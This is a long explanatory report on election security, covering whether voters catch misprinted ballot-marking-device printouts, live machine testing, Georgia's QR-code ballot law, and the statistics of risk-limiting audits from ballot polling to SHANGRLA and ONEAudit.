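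To remove motivation as a factor, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in the follow-up study *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, told 64 people that their job was to find any differences between the printout and their votes, and let them keep their lists. The participants made four mistakes across 1,440 contests, and three of these were missed changes, out of roughly 220 that the experimenters had made. Checking took an average of 57 seconds for a ballot with five contests and 226 seconds for one with forty.

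So people can check a printout almost perfectly if they know it may contain errors, have a list to compare it with and take nearly four minutes over a long ballot. Voters in real elections spend far less time. Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks watched voters at a polling place in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, during a May 2018 primary. Appel reports in *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* that half the voters did not inspect the printout at all, and the rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests. That is about a fifth of a second per contest, compared with more than five seconds in the follow-up experiment. A 2021 field study by Haynes and Hood also timed voters in Georgia. Stark and Xie cite both studies for their statement that voters generally spend less than three seconds on the printout.

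Wallach objects that the Tennessee study was not a controlled experiment and cannot predict how many errors voters would catch. He is right that watching people at a real election shows only how long they looked, because ballot secrecy hides what they had chosen. The mock elections avoid this problem, but their participants had nothing at stake. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore expect real voters to look more often than their participants did, and in Tennessee the share who looked was about twice as large. But four seconds is too short to read eighteen names, so the low detection rates in the unprompted experiments are probably close to those of real voters.

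### How many complaints would officials receive?

Bernhard and colleagues also built a simple model of what officials would see during a successful attack. Let *m* be the reported margin as a fraction of the ballots, and let *d* be the fraction of misprinted ballots that voters notice, report and correct. Each switched vote moves the margin by two votes, so wrong votes must survive on at least *m*/2 of the ballots to change the winner. Voters correct some of them, so the machines have to misprint *m*/(2(1 − *d*)) of the ballots. The fraction of voters who complain is then at least

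*a* = (*m*/2) × *d*/(1 − *d*).

Suppose 100,000 people vote on BMDs at 100 polling places, and misprinted ballots make the wrong candidate win by one percentage point, or 1,000 votes. At least 500 misprinted votes must have gone uncorrected. If voters catch 6.6 percent of misprints, as they did in Ann Arbor without prompting, the machines must have misprinted about 535 ballots, and about 35 voters complained, or roughly one for every three polling places. If voters catch 20 percent, there are 125 complaints. At 86 percent, the best result in the experiment, there are about 3,070, or some 30 at every polling place. Complaints rise steeply because each corrected ballot adds a complaint and forces the attacker to misprint another ballot.

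Officials would have to pick out those 35 complaints from the ordinary ones. Voters ask for replacement ballots even when the machines work, because they touch the wrong name or change their minds. Wallach assumes for the sake of argument that 1 percent of voters do this, which here means 1,000 replacements. Chance alone would move that number by about 30 in either direction, so another 35 would not stand out.

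A low alarm threshold would catch more attacks but also let a small group of false complainants disrupt an election. If the margin is half a percentage point, a rule that triggers an investigation when 0.1 percent of voters complain works only if voters catch more than 29 percent of misprints. A rule that triggers a new election when 1 percent complain works only if they catch more than 80 percent.

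An attack that misprints ballots is easier to detect where few voters use BMDs. In Maryland, most voters mark ballots by hand and 1.8 percent use a BMD. To overturn the same half-point margin there, an attacker would have to alter a large share of the BMD ballots. One percent of BMD users would then complain even if voters caught only 6.7 percent of the misprints, which is about the rate for unprompted voters in Ann Arbor. If the share of voters using BMDs is less than half the margin, misprinting cannot change the winner. This is a strong reason to reserve the machines for voters who need them, and it holds even if voters don't get better at checking their ballots.

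### Can officials test the machines instead?

Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, accepts that malicious software could get into ballot-marking devices (BMDs) but thinks officials can catch it. His main proposal is live auditing. During voting hours, auditors use ordinary machines to enter votes from a script, compare the printout with the script and keep the test ballot out of the ballot box. An auditor who finds a mismatch has much better evidence than a voter does, because the script shows what the auditor meant to enter.

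If a machine misprints each ballot with probability *p*, then *n* tests will catch at least one misprint with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For misprints on 1 percent of ballots, 300 tests give about a 95 percent chance of detection and 500 give more than 99 percent. The number of tests needed does not grow with the number of voters, so the method suits large counties. Wallach uses the example of Harris County, Texas, where about 1.2 million people voted in November 2018. Spreading 500 tests over the early voting period there would mean less than one test a day at each early voting centre.

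He also recommends that officials track replacement ballots during voting. In a county-wide contest of that size, an attack that shifted the margin by more than 0.3 percentage points would produce an unusual number of replacements, even if only one affected voter in ten noticed.

Stark and Xie reply that the formula assumes machines misprint at random, and an attacker has no reason to choose ballots at random. Malicious software could alter votes only when a voting session looked unlike a test. Auditors would therefore have to imitate the full range of real voters, both in whom they choose and in how they use the machine. Wallach thinks officials could model voters' behavior from past ballots and machine logs, and calls this a tractable engineering problem. Stark and Xie calculate that even with a simplified list of about six million possible ways to use a BMD, auditors would have to observe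 at least 1.08 million voters in detail to guarantee a 95 percent chance of catching changes to 5 percent of the votes. Very few jurisdictions have that many voters, and watching them so closely would violate their privacy.

That figure is a worst case over every possible pattern of voter behaviour. Real voters are more predictable, so a good statistical model, perhaps one built with AI, might need less data. But the system would be defensible only if officials could prove that the model was good enough, which would be hard. An attacker whose software had run on the machines in earlier elections might also know more about the voters than the officials did.

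Much of the remaining disagreement concerns the size of the election. In 2020 the median turnout across US jurisdictions was 4,470 voters, according to Stark and Xie. In a jurisdiction of that size, altering 23 votes shifts the margin by more than one percentage point. Even if auditors could check the printouts of randomly chosen real voters, they would have to check 546 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 23 altered votes. Counting replacement ballots works even less well in small places. Suppose the margin is one point, 7 percent of affected voters notice, and officials know that the normal replacement rate is exactly 1 percent. The election would need about 893,000 voters to keep both missed attacks and false alarms down to 5 percent.

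Wallach objects that Stark chose an unusually small election, when the counties that favour ballot-marking devices tend to be large. But he concedes that large counties contain small contests. In a close city contest within Harris County, 300 county-wide tests would have only about a 10 percent chance of detecting an attack on 400 ballots. Wallach proposes sending extra auditors wherever a contest looks tempting to an attacker. Live testing may therefore be useful against a crude attack on a large contest, but the case for relying on it in a town election is weak. When Stark and Xie last revised their paper, in 2022, they knew of no jurisdiction that had tried live testing.

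A test that detects misprinting would also leave officials without a result. Wallach agrees that nobody can reconstruct votes from misprinted ballots, and he compares the situation to a flood that destroys the ballot boxes. The governor would declare an emergency and the state would vote again. He argues that this prospect deters attackers, who gain nothing from a rerun. It would not deter an attacker who wants disorder. Such an attacker may not even need to hack anything. Stark and Xie observe that someone could undermine a system that relies on counts of replacement ballots by encouraging voters to ask for replacements, which is legal. AI makes it possible to run such a campaign for little money.

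### Voters who need a machine

The best argument for ballot-marking devices (BMDs) is that some people cannot vote privately without one. The federal Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires private and independent voting, and some disability organisations favour BMDs as the way to provide it (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2022). A BMD can read the ballot aloud, enlarge the text, offer other languages and accept input from buttons, so voters who cannot see a printed ballot or hold a pen can mark their own ballots.

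Wallach thinks other voters benefit too. A working BMD stops people from choosing too many candidates, points out contests they have skipped and leaves no ambiguous marks. It also holds thousands of versions of the ballot, which helps at vote centres that serve a whole county. Appel, DeMillo and Stark answer that precinct scanners can also warn voters about skipped contests and extra votes, and that printers can produce the right blank ballot on demand. They cite usability studies in which voters made errors 0.6 percent of the time on hand-marked ballots and 2.5 to 3.7 percent of the time on machines, but they acknowledge that better screen designs could narrow the gap. They also cite an estimate that BMDs for all of Georgia's voters would cost three to five times as much as pens, scanners and ballot printers.

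These points favour having most voters mark their ballots by hand and keeping BMDs for those who want or need them. But when only a few people use a machine, poll workers may neglect it or fail to set it up. Its printouts may also be recognisable among the hand-marked ballots, which threatens the secrecy of those votes. Appel and colleagues respond that officials should maintain the equipment properly, and that some BMDs already make marks that look much like a pen's.

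The voters who most need a BMD may be least able to check its printout. Stark and Xie knew of no certified BMD that gave blind voters a way to confirm that the printout matched their choices. Without one, these voters cannot verify their paper record. Restricting BMDs to a small group protects the outcome of most contests, because the group casts too few votes to change them, but it does not protect the voters in the group. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that polling places provide a separate device, with no network connection, that reads the printed ballot back to the voter. This would help disabled voters whatever voting method everyone else used.

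### Georgia and its QR codes

Georgia's scanners count votes from the QR codes that its ballot-marking devices print. In 2024 the legislature passed Senate Bill 189, which made the printed text the official vote for counts, recounts and audits, and banned counting coded votes starting July 1, 2026.

The deadline arrived without a replacement. Governor Brian Kemp called a special session, and on June 23 lawmakers voted to postpone the change (ABC News, *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*, 2026). One of the bill's supporters warned that counties might otherwise have to count every midterm vote by hand. Some voting rights activists also wanted a delay because they feared confusion at the polls. The lawmakers added a requirement for hand recounts in contests for eight statewide offices, but only when the contest is one of the first two on the ballot and the margin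 is within half a percentage point. Contests for Congress are exempt. Two days later, *Georgia election bill deadlines* (Dukes, 2026) described the postponement as a new law.

Georgia had a cheaper option, according to Princeton CITP. Its existing polling-place scanners can count pre-printed ballots that voters mark with a pen, without software changes.

Georgia Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, the state's chief election official, defends the ballot-marking devices (BMDs). His office's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (July 9, 2026) reports an audit of ballot images from the June runoff. The audit found 23 discrepancies among 1,111,856 ballots, all of them on hand-marked ballots and none on the 1,079,408 ballots from BMDs. Raffensperger concluded that hand-marked ballots carry an inherent risk.

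The numbers imply that about 32,400 voters marked ballots by hand and roughly seven in 10,000 of those ballots showed a discrepancy. This is reasonable evidence that software reads printed text more consistently than pen marks, but not that the BMDs printed what the voters chose. The audit checked the count against pictures of the ballots, and a picture of a BMD printout shows only what the machine printed. If a BMD had switched a vote in both the text and the QR code, the audit would have found no discrepancy. The 23 doubtful hand-marked ballots still carry the voters' own marks for a person to examine, and they did not change the winner of any of the 91 contests.

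The ban on counting QR codes now takes effect on January 1, 2028. Groves (2026) reports in *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028* that a nine-member committee will recommend standards for a new system based on "hand-marked paper ballots". But lawmakers kept older wording that defines the official vote as text marked and printed by an electronic machine. Marilyn Marks, who now runs a group that advocates paper ballots, says this wording all but guarantees another touchscreen system. Representative Victor Anderson, who helped lead the legislature's study of the question, says it governs only how the state counts votes, not how voters mark them. If Marks is right, voters will be able to read what the scanners count, but a computer will still have printed it.

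## Risk-limiting audits: how a random sample bounds the chance of a wrong winner

If the paper ballots show what voters chose, a complete and accurate hand count finds the real winner. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) calls such a count the simplest risk-limiting audit, but generally a waste of resources, because a few hundred ballots drawn at random can give strong evidence about millions. Unlike a spot check, a risk-limiting audit (RLA) has a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to stop, and it continues to a full hand count if the evidence never meets that rule. According to MIT Election Lab, seven states required RLAs as of August 2026, while thirty-six required traditional audits.

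### What the risk limit means

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. It applies whatever the cause, including programming errors, broken scanners and fraud. Officials have to set the limit before the audit starts.

A 5 percent risk limit means that if a reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a 5 percent chance of failing to correct it. People often misread this as 95 percent confidence that a particular result is right. Suppose a state audits 1,000 contests at this limit, and ten have the wrong reported winner. On average, the audits leave at most half of one wrong outcome uncorrected, so at most about one final result in 2,000 is wrong. If an attacker had reversed all 1,000 contests, audits with the same limit would leave at most 50 wrong outcomes uncorrected on average, but every result they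 confirmed without a full count would be wrong. Calculating how likely a particular result is to be right also requires the rate at which reported outcomes are wrong before the audit, which nobody knows.

An RLA is a statistical test whose null hypothesis (the assumption that the evidence must overcome) is that the reported winner did not win. This puts the burden of proof on the reported result. A tiny sample gives too little evidence to reject that assumption, so the audit has to continue. If auditors instead assumed that the result was right and looked for evidence against it, a tiny sample would nearly always let the result stand.

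A risk-limiting audit cannot overturn a correct outcome if the hand count is accurate, because only a full hand count can change the result. When the reported outcome is correct, an unlucky sample only means that auditors have to count more ballots by hand.

### The steps and their order

An audit in Merced County, California, after the November 2011 election shows how the steps fit together. Lindeman and Stark describe it in detail.

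1. **Commit to the results and the manifest.** The ballot manifest lists where all the ballots are and how many lie in each container. Merced's voting system could not report how it had read individual ballots, so the county scanned all 7,120 of them and a doctoral student, Kai Wang, interpreted the scans with his own software. His totals gave the same winners as the official count. The organisers posted his interpretation of every ballot on a website before the audit, so that anyone could check that nobody changed it later.
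2. **Draw a random seed in public.** Each of the four people present contributed two digits.
3. **Select the ballots.** A public algorithm turned the seed into 198 numbers between 1 and 7,120, and the manifest showed which sheet each number meant. If a manifest lists batches of 230, 312 and 280 ballots, for example, number 254 is the 24th sheet in the second batch.
4. **Read them by hand,** under rules for interpreting marks that officials settled beforehand.
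5. **Compute the risk,** which measures how easily a wrong outcome could have produced a sample this favourable to the reported winner.
6. **Stop, enlarge the sample or count everything.** In Merced all 198 ballots matched Wang's records, which confirmed the mayoral contest and a city council contest at a 10 percent risk limit. With more discrepancies the auditors would have drawn more ballots, and if the risk had stayed too high they would have counted all 7,120. A full count replaces the reported result if the two differ.

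The seed has to come after the commitment. In the mayoral contest, Wang's records gave the winner a margin of 192 votes. A record that wrongly turns a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner moves the margin by two, so if the reported winner had lost or tied, at least 96 of the 7,120 records must have been wrong. The chance that 198 random draws miss all 96 is about 7 percent, within the 10 percent limit. But somebody who knew the 198 numbers in advance could have kept those records accurate and falsified others, and the audit would have found 198 perfect matches every time. Somebody who could edit the records after the draw could have achieved the same result. The manifest must also be finalized before the draw, because otherwise whoever keeps it could decide afterward which sheet counts as ballot 254.

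Lindeman and Stark recommend generating a seed from a physical source of randomness, such as dice rolls, with several people contributing so that one honest participant can prevent a rigged draw. An algorithm then expands the seed into a list of ballots to inspect. The same seed always gives the same list, so any observer can rerun the algorithm to check it. They advise against letting officials pick ballots as they please, drawing slips of paper, and using proprietary software such as Excel, because observers cannot confirm that every ballot had the same chance of selection.

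### Ballot polling

Ballot polling requires the least from the voting equipment of any audit method. Auditors draw a sample of paper ballots, as in an opinion poll, and check whether the votes on them favour the reported winner strongly enough. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) presents the best-known version, and *RAIRE* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2019) sets out its arithmetic.

Let *s* be the winner's reported share of the votes cast for the two candidates, and let α be the risk limit. Auditors keep a running number *T*, which starts at 1. For each ballot they draw, they

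- multiply *T* by 2*s* if it shows a vote for the reported winner;
- multiply *T* by 2(1 − *s*) if it shows a vote for the loser;
- leave *T* alone if it shows no valid vote.

*T* measures how many times more probable the sample so far would be if the reported vote shares were right than if the contest were a tie. The audit can stop once *T* reaches 1/α, where α is the risk limit, so a 5 percent limit requires a *T* of 20.

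Suppose the reported result is 55 percent to 45, a 10-point margin. A vote for the winner multiplies *T* by 1.1, and a vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. If the first five ballots are winner, winner, loser, blank and winner, then *T* goes to 1.10, 1.21, 1.089, 1.089 and 1.198. Even if every sampled ballot were for the winner, *T* would not pass 20 until the 32nd ballot.

If the contest was really a tie, half the valid votes multiply *T* by 1.1 and half multiply it by 0.9, so on average it stays where it is. *T* then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game. The gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, because if the chance were higher, quitting at 20 would be profitable on average, which is impossible in a fair game. If the reported winner actually lost, *T* falls on average, and the chance of it reaching the threshold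 of 20 is even smaller.

Mathematicians call the gambler's fortune in a fair game a martingale, and *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) derives BRAVO's risk limit from this property. The limit covers the whole audit, so auditors may check *T* after every ballot and stop the first time it reaches 20. Repeated checking would inflate the error rate of an ordinary significance test.

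The chance of confirming a wrong winner is at most 5 percent, and it comes close to that only when the true result is nearly a tie. If a candidate who reportedly won by 10 points actually lost by 10 points, applying the same argument to *T*³ shows that *T* has at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of ever reaching 20.

When the reported shares are accurate, Blom and colleagues give the expected number of ballots as approximately

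[ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2*s*)] / [*p*₁ ln(2*s*) + *p*₂ ln(2 − 2*s*)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the fractions of all ballots that show votes for the winner and the loser. For the 10-point race this is 3.043/0.00501, or about 608 ballots. For a 1-point race it is about 60,000. Cutting the margin to a tenth multiplies the work by a hundred, because a sample has to be very large before it can distinguish 50.5 percent from 50.

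The number of ballots cast hardly affects how many an audit needs to sample. In 2008 Barack Obama received 61.1 percent of the vote in California, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots out of 13.7 million would have been enough to confirm his win at a 10 percent risk limit. Lindeman and colleagues found that the median expected sample across 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008 was 307 ballots. Ballot polling becomes impractical in close local contests. A sample of 60,000 ballots is more than thirteen times the median turnout in a US jurisdiction, so an audit that needed one there would in effect be a full count.

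Officials rarely draw one ballot at a time, because fetching boxes takes longer than reading ballots. Two later methods, MINERVA and PROVIDENCE, suit audits that draw ballots in large rounds. *PROVIDENCE* (2022) describes how the Rhode Island Board of Elections used the PROVIDENCE method in an audit.

### Ballot-level comparison

If the voting system can export a cast-vote record (CVR) for every ballot and auditors can find the sheet that belongs to each record, they can compare the two directly. This comparison audit needs far fewer ballots than ballot polling, which relies only on the proportion of votes for each candidate in the sample. Nearly every ballot should match its record, so even a short run of matches is strong evidence that errors are rare.

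Auditors score a mismatch by its effect on the margin. An overstatement is an error that made the winner's lead look larger than it was. If the paper shows a vote for the loser, the overstatement is two votes if the system recorded a vote for the winner and one if it recorded no vote. An understatement is an error that hurt the winner, so it counts in favour of the reported outcome. The diluted margin, *m*, is the reported margin in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. If 10,000 ballots are cast and the winner gets 4,000 votes to the runner-up's 3,500, the diluted margin is 5 percent. Dividing by all the ballots allows for machines that misread blank ballots as votes or votes as blanks.

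If the reported winner really lost or tied, the overstatements must add up to at least the whole reported margin. None can exceed two votes, so at least *m*/2 of the records are wrong. At a 10-point margin that is 5 percent of them, and the chance that *n* random draws find only matches is at most 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 59. The published formula in Blom and colleagues comes out slightly higher:

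*n* ≈ 2γ ln(1/α) / *m*.

With the value of γ that Lindeman and Stark use, 1.03905, it gives about 62 ballots.

Setting the factor γ above 1 requires a slightly larger sample but lets the audit recover from a serious error. In the 10-point race, each match multiplies the measured risk by about 0.95, a one-vote overstatement multiplies it by 1.8, and a two-vote overstatement multiplies it by 25. If γ were exactly 1, a single two-vote overstatement would make the formula divide by zero, and only a full hand count could finish the audit.

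For a 10 percent limit Lindeman and Stark reduce all this to a rule that observers can work out by hand. The audit may stop after *n* ballots if

*n* ≥ [4.8 + 1.4(*o*₁ + 5*o*₂ − 0.6*u*₁ − 4.4*u*₂)] / *m*,

where *o*₁ and *o*₂ count the one-vote and two-vote overstatements so far, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ count the understatements. At a diluted margin of 5 percent, 96 clean ballots are enough. Each one-vote overstatement adds 28 ballots and each two-vote overstatement adds 140. Pen marks make occasional one-vote errors inevitable, since a scanner may miss a faint mark or read a stray one. A working system should almost never give one candidate's vote to another.

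The table shows the expected sample sizes from the two formulas for a two-candidate race at a 5 percent risk limit, assuming that every ballot has a valid vote and the reported count is exactly right.

| Margin | Ballot polling | Ballot-level comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 608 | 62 |
| 5 points | 2,415 | 125 |
| 2 points | about 15,000 | 311 |
| 1 point | about 60,000 | 623 |

A losing candidate might fairly object that a 5 percent risk limit is too high. Lowering the limit takes relatively few extra ballots, because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In the 1-point race, a 1 percent limit raises the comparison sample from 623 ballots to about 960, and a 0.1 percent limit raises it to about 1,440.

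To compare a machine record with its paper ballot, auditors first have to find the ballot. Polling-place scanners drop ballots into a bin in no fixed order, to protect secrecy, so finding one can mean searching the whole bin. Batch comparison avoids this search. Auditors choose whole batches at random, such as all the ballots from one precinct, count them by hand and compare the subtotals with the machine's. Errors may be concentrated in a few batches, so auditors still need to sample many batches, which means counting a lot of ballots. Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts. In Connecticut, batch comparison in a race with a 1 percent margin and a 5 percent risk limit would mean reading more than 500,000 ballots, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller,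 Harrison and Russell, 2026).

### Many voting rules, one test

The methods above suit contests in which the candidate with the most votes wins. Statisticians used to need a new audit for each of the other voting rules. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) replaced these with a framework called SHANGRLA, in which every audit checks whether the average of some list of numbers is greater than one half.

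The function that turns ballots into numbers is called an assorter. For a race between Alice and Bob, it gives a ballot 1 if it shows a vote for Alice, 0 if it shows a vote for Bob and ½ otherwise. In the contest above, Alice has 4,000 votes, Bob has 3,500 and 2,500 ballots have no valid vote for either, so the average is (4,000 + 1,250)/10,000, or 0.525. The average exceeds one half exactly when Alice has more votes than Bob. If Alice needs a two-thirds majority, the assorter gives 0.75 for a vote for Alice, 0 for a valid vote for anyone else and ½ for an invalid ballot, and the average again exceeds one half exactly when she has enough votes. With several candidates, the audit uses one assorter for each pair of a winner and a loser. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) extends the idea to party-list elections.

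Comparison audits can be described in the same way, except that the numbers are rescaled errors in the records instead of votes. Their average exceeds one half exactly when the errors are too small to have changed the outcome.

Statisticians usually have to make each test stricter when they test many statements at once. The audit does not need this adjustment because it stops only when it has accepted every statement. If the outcome is wrong, at least one statement is false, and the chance of wrongly accepting that one is at most 5 percent. Requiring the audit to accept the others as well cannot make stopping more likely.

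In an audit of an instant-runoff contest, choosing the right statements to test can greatly reduce the number of ballots to check. Voters rank the candidates, and the count repeatedly eliminates whoever is last and passes those ballots to the next choice. Blom and colleagues give an example with five candidates and 21,999 ballots in which the two weakest candidates have 500 and 499 first preferences. Confirming by ballot polling which of them was eliminated first would take an expected 13 million draws, even though their order doesn't affect who wins. The winner has 10,000 first preferences, and no rival appears at any rank on more than 9,000 ballots, so no rival could overtake the winner under any order of elimination. Four statements of this kind, one for each rival, are enough to confirm the winner. By the comparison formula, the one with the smallest margin needs about 137 ballots at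 a 5 percent risk limit. San Francisco tried the SHANGRLA software on an instant-runoff contest in a pilot audit in November 2019.

### ONEAudit: records for only some of the ballots

Many counties have linked records for mail ballots, which staff scan in order at a central office, but not for ballots cast at polling places. Stark (2023), in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*, showed that auditors can invent the missing records, as long as the records add up to the reported totals. This works because the total overstatement is the margin in the records minus the margin on the paper, so any two sets of records with the same totals overstate the margin by the same amount. A test that works with the real records therefore also works with invented ones, although it may need more ballots.

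The method, ONEAudit, gives every ballot in a precinct an artificial record equal to the precinct's average vote. If a precinct of 1,000 ballots reported 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob, each record is a net 0.8 votes for Alice. A paper ballot for Alice then nearly matches its record, and the match is closer in more lopsided precincts.

Stark's worked example has 20,000 ballots, a diluted margin of 5 percent and a risk limit of 5 percent. Half the ballots were cast by mail and have individual records linked to them. The other half came from ten precincts and have no such records. A ballot-polling audit would need to sample about 2,300 ballots. A ballot-comparison audit would need only about 125, but every precinct ballot would first have to be rescanned to create linked records. If each precinct split 900 to 100, with five favoring each candidate, batch comparison would need about 7,250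 ballots and ONEAudit about 800. If the splits were 990 to 10, batch comparison would need about 5,300 and ONEAudit about 170. If the precincts were evenly divided, the artificial records ONEAudit uses for their ballots would carry almost no information, and it would lose its advantage over polling. Stark also estimates that Georgia's 2022 audit, which tabulated more than 231,000 sheets, could have reached its conclusion with about 1,300.

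### Manifests, parliaments and transferable votes

The counts so far leave out the work of making the manifest. Best practice is to count the sheets in every container by hand, because an error in the manifest about as large as the margin can void the risk limit. Fuller and colleagues estimate that in large states with moderate margins, this takes 95 to 99 percent of the total audit time. They propose weighing or measuring the stacks to estimate their sizes, checking the scanners' figures against those estimates, and then hand-counting the sheets in a random sample of batches. If all the sampled batches pass, the remaining error is probably small, and the auditors count the chance that it isn't toward the risk limit. In their model of California at a 3 percent margin, this cuts the time by a factor of about 438 for comparison audits and 27 for polling audits. No state has yet reported using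 the method.

The same paper proposes a way to avoid searching for matching sheets. Where scanners print a random identifier on each ballot, auditors can pick a sheet first, read its number and then look up the record. This method could miss false records if numbers were duplicated, so the audit also tests for repeats. In Connecticut, at a 1 percent margin, the audit would need 55 percent fewer ballots than the best polling methods.

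In a parliamentary system, voters may care less about any one seat than about who can form a government. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) suggested auditing the majority itself, and *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026) developed and simulated a method. In India's 2014 election, the Bharatiya Janata Party won 282 of 543 seats and needed 272 for a majority. For that majority to be false, at least 11 of the 282 wins would have to be wrong. The auditors keep a number like *T* for each seat and multiply the 11 smallest. When the product reaches 20, they can confirm the majority at a 5 percent risk limit, even if none of those 11 seats has enough evidence by itself.

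In simulations this typically took a few hundred thousand ballots, compared with about 250 million to confirm all 282 seats. The number depends on how auditors divide their sampling among seats. Under one scheme, which kept sampling the weakest seats, it rose from about 400,000 ballots to 3.8 million when five of the reported wins were false, because auditors kept looking for evidence that did not exist. The method also needs a party or alliance declared before the vote, so it cannot confirm a coalition that parties negotiate afterwards.

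The single transferable vote, which fills several seats from ranked ballots, is the hardest common voting rule to audit. A candidate who reaches a quota wins a seat, and the surplus passes to those voters' next choices at reduced weight. *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2025) builds audits from statements that a candidate reached the quota, together with upper and lower bounds on the weight passed on. But the order in which candidates are elected or eliminated can decide who wins. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Heitzmann, 2026) examines a Scottish council ward that elected three members in 2012. One candidate passed the quota by 0.37 of a vote. If that candidate had fallen short, later transfers would have given the last seat to someone else, so no sample could have confirmed the result.

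Heitzmann maps every sequence of elections and eliminations that small errors could have produced. If all the sequences end with the same winners, auditors need only show that the true count follows one of them. The method works better under the Meek rule, which lets elected candidates go on receiving votes and recalculates the quota as the count proceeds. In the Scottish ward, the tightest margin under Meek is 46.87 votes out of 3,689 ballots. Meek would also have elected a different third member, so a legislature can't treat the choice of rule as a technical detail of auditing.

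### Why a more skilful attacker does not loosen the bound

None of these calculations includes an estimate of how likely an attack is or how skilled the attacker is. In ballot polling, if the outcome is wrong, the reported winner has at most half of the two candidates' votes on the paper, so *T* cannot grow on average, whatever the software did. In a comparison audit, if the outcome is wrong, the overstatements total at least the reported margin. A ballot drawn at random then has an average overstatement of at least *m*, whether the false records are all in one precinct or scattered over a thousand.

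Fixed rules for choosing precincts don't bound the chance of a wrong winner. Suppose a county has 1,000 precincts, counts ten by hand and compares the totals. An attacker who altered the results in ten precincts would escape detection about 90 percent of the time, however large the changes were.

Fuller and colleagues state the guarantee as a game against an adversary who may inspect every ballot, sort the ballots into batches, assign their identifiers and write the entire tabulation. The rough batch sizes must be accurate within a stated tolerance, and all the adversary's choices must be final before the auditors draw the sample. The risk limit then holds against every such adversary, whether a careless programmer or an AI system that has studied every previous audit, because neither can arrange for the altered records to fall outside a sample that has not been drawn yet.

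An attacker can still make the audit expensive. Officials sample more ballots when they find discrepancies, so even errors too few to change the winner may force a full hand count. The bound applies only to the contests that officials audit.

### What the bound takes for granted

The most important assumption of a risk-limiting audit (RLA) is that a full hand count of the paper ballots would show the true winner. This may not hold if machines misprinted ballots or somebody tampered with them in storage. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that the paper is intact, an RLA "might be mere theater".

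The auditors also need an upper limit on how many ballots there are. Stark notes that if any number could be missing, any candidate could be the true winner. The limit has to come from outside the voting system, for instance from a hand-checked count of voters who signed in. Suppose the limit is 10,000 and the system has records for only 9,950 ballots. Stark's procedure adds 50 phantom ballots to the draw and treats the missing paper as a vote for the loser whenever a phantom is drawn, which he calls turning phantoms into "evil zombies". Each phantom drawn counts as a one-vote overstatement, so lost ballots make the audit longer without weakening its guarantee.

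The selection of ballots must be unpredictable, and whoever retrieves them must bring back the exact ones selected. Even perfectly random selection is useless if someone swaps a ballot on the way to the audit table.

Sampling also makes each human reading very important. If the reported outcome in Merced had been wrong, only about 2.7 of the 198 sampled ballots, on average, could have had false records. A team that misread three ballots, through dishonesty or fatigue, could have confirmed the wrong winner. Observers therefore need to see the marks themselves, and it probably helps if the readers do not know what the machine recorded.

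The last requirement is that anyone can repeat the arithmetic. To do so, outsiders need the reported results, the manifest, the seed, the algorithm and the reading of each sampled ballot. They can do the calculation by hand for the simpler audits. The smallest sample that could have confirmed the Merced result was 4.8 divided by the diluted margin of 0.027, or 178 ballots.

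## Audits as states run them, and audits of ballot images

A risk-limiting audit limits the chance of confirming a wrong winner only when officials follow its procedure, and each state has written its own rules. Published counts of the states that run these audits differ. MIT Election Lab counts seven that require them. The Texas Secretary of State counts 16 besides Texas, in a press release in The Gilmer Mirror, *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026). In 2024 the AJC, an Atlanta newspaper, counted five that held one after every election. The figures probably differ because some states only run pilots or hold audits on an official's order rather than under a law.

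To judge a state's audit, a reader needs to know which contests it covers, what its risk limit is, what kind of paper the auditors read, whether officials finish it before they certify the result, and whether a failed audit leads to a full hand count that replaces the result. Colorado, Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas differ on most of these points.

| State | Contests in a recent audit | What auditors draw | Must finish before certification | Most common paper |
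|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | November 2025: one statewide, plus one in each county that uses voting machines | Single ballots | Yes | Hand-marked |
| Georgia | November 2026: 20 | Whole batches | Yes | Printed by BMDs |
| Pennsylvania | 2026 primary: one | Whole batches | Yes | Hand-marked |
| Texas | November 2026: one | Single ballots | No | Printed by BMDs |

### Which contests, and how much paper

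Georgia's May 2026 primary included 1,785 contests. The risk-limiting audit covered two of them, the Republican primary for US Senate and the Democratic primary for governor, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). Election workers counted 706 batches by hand and confirmed both outcomes at a 5 percent risk limit. The Republican contest went to a runoff in June, and the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) reports a separate audit of that vote. The May audit would not have corrected a wrong outcome reported by software in any of the other 1,783 contests.

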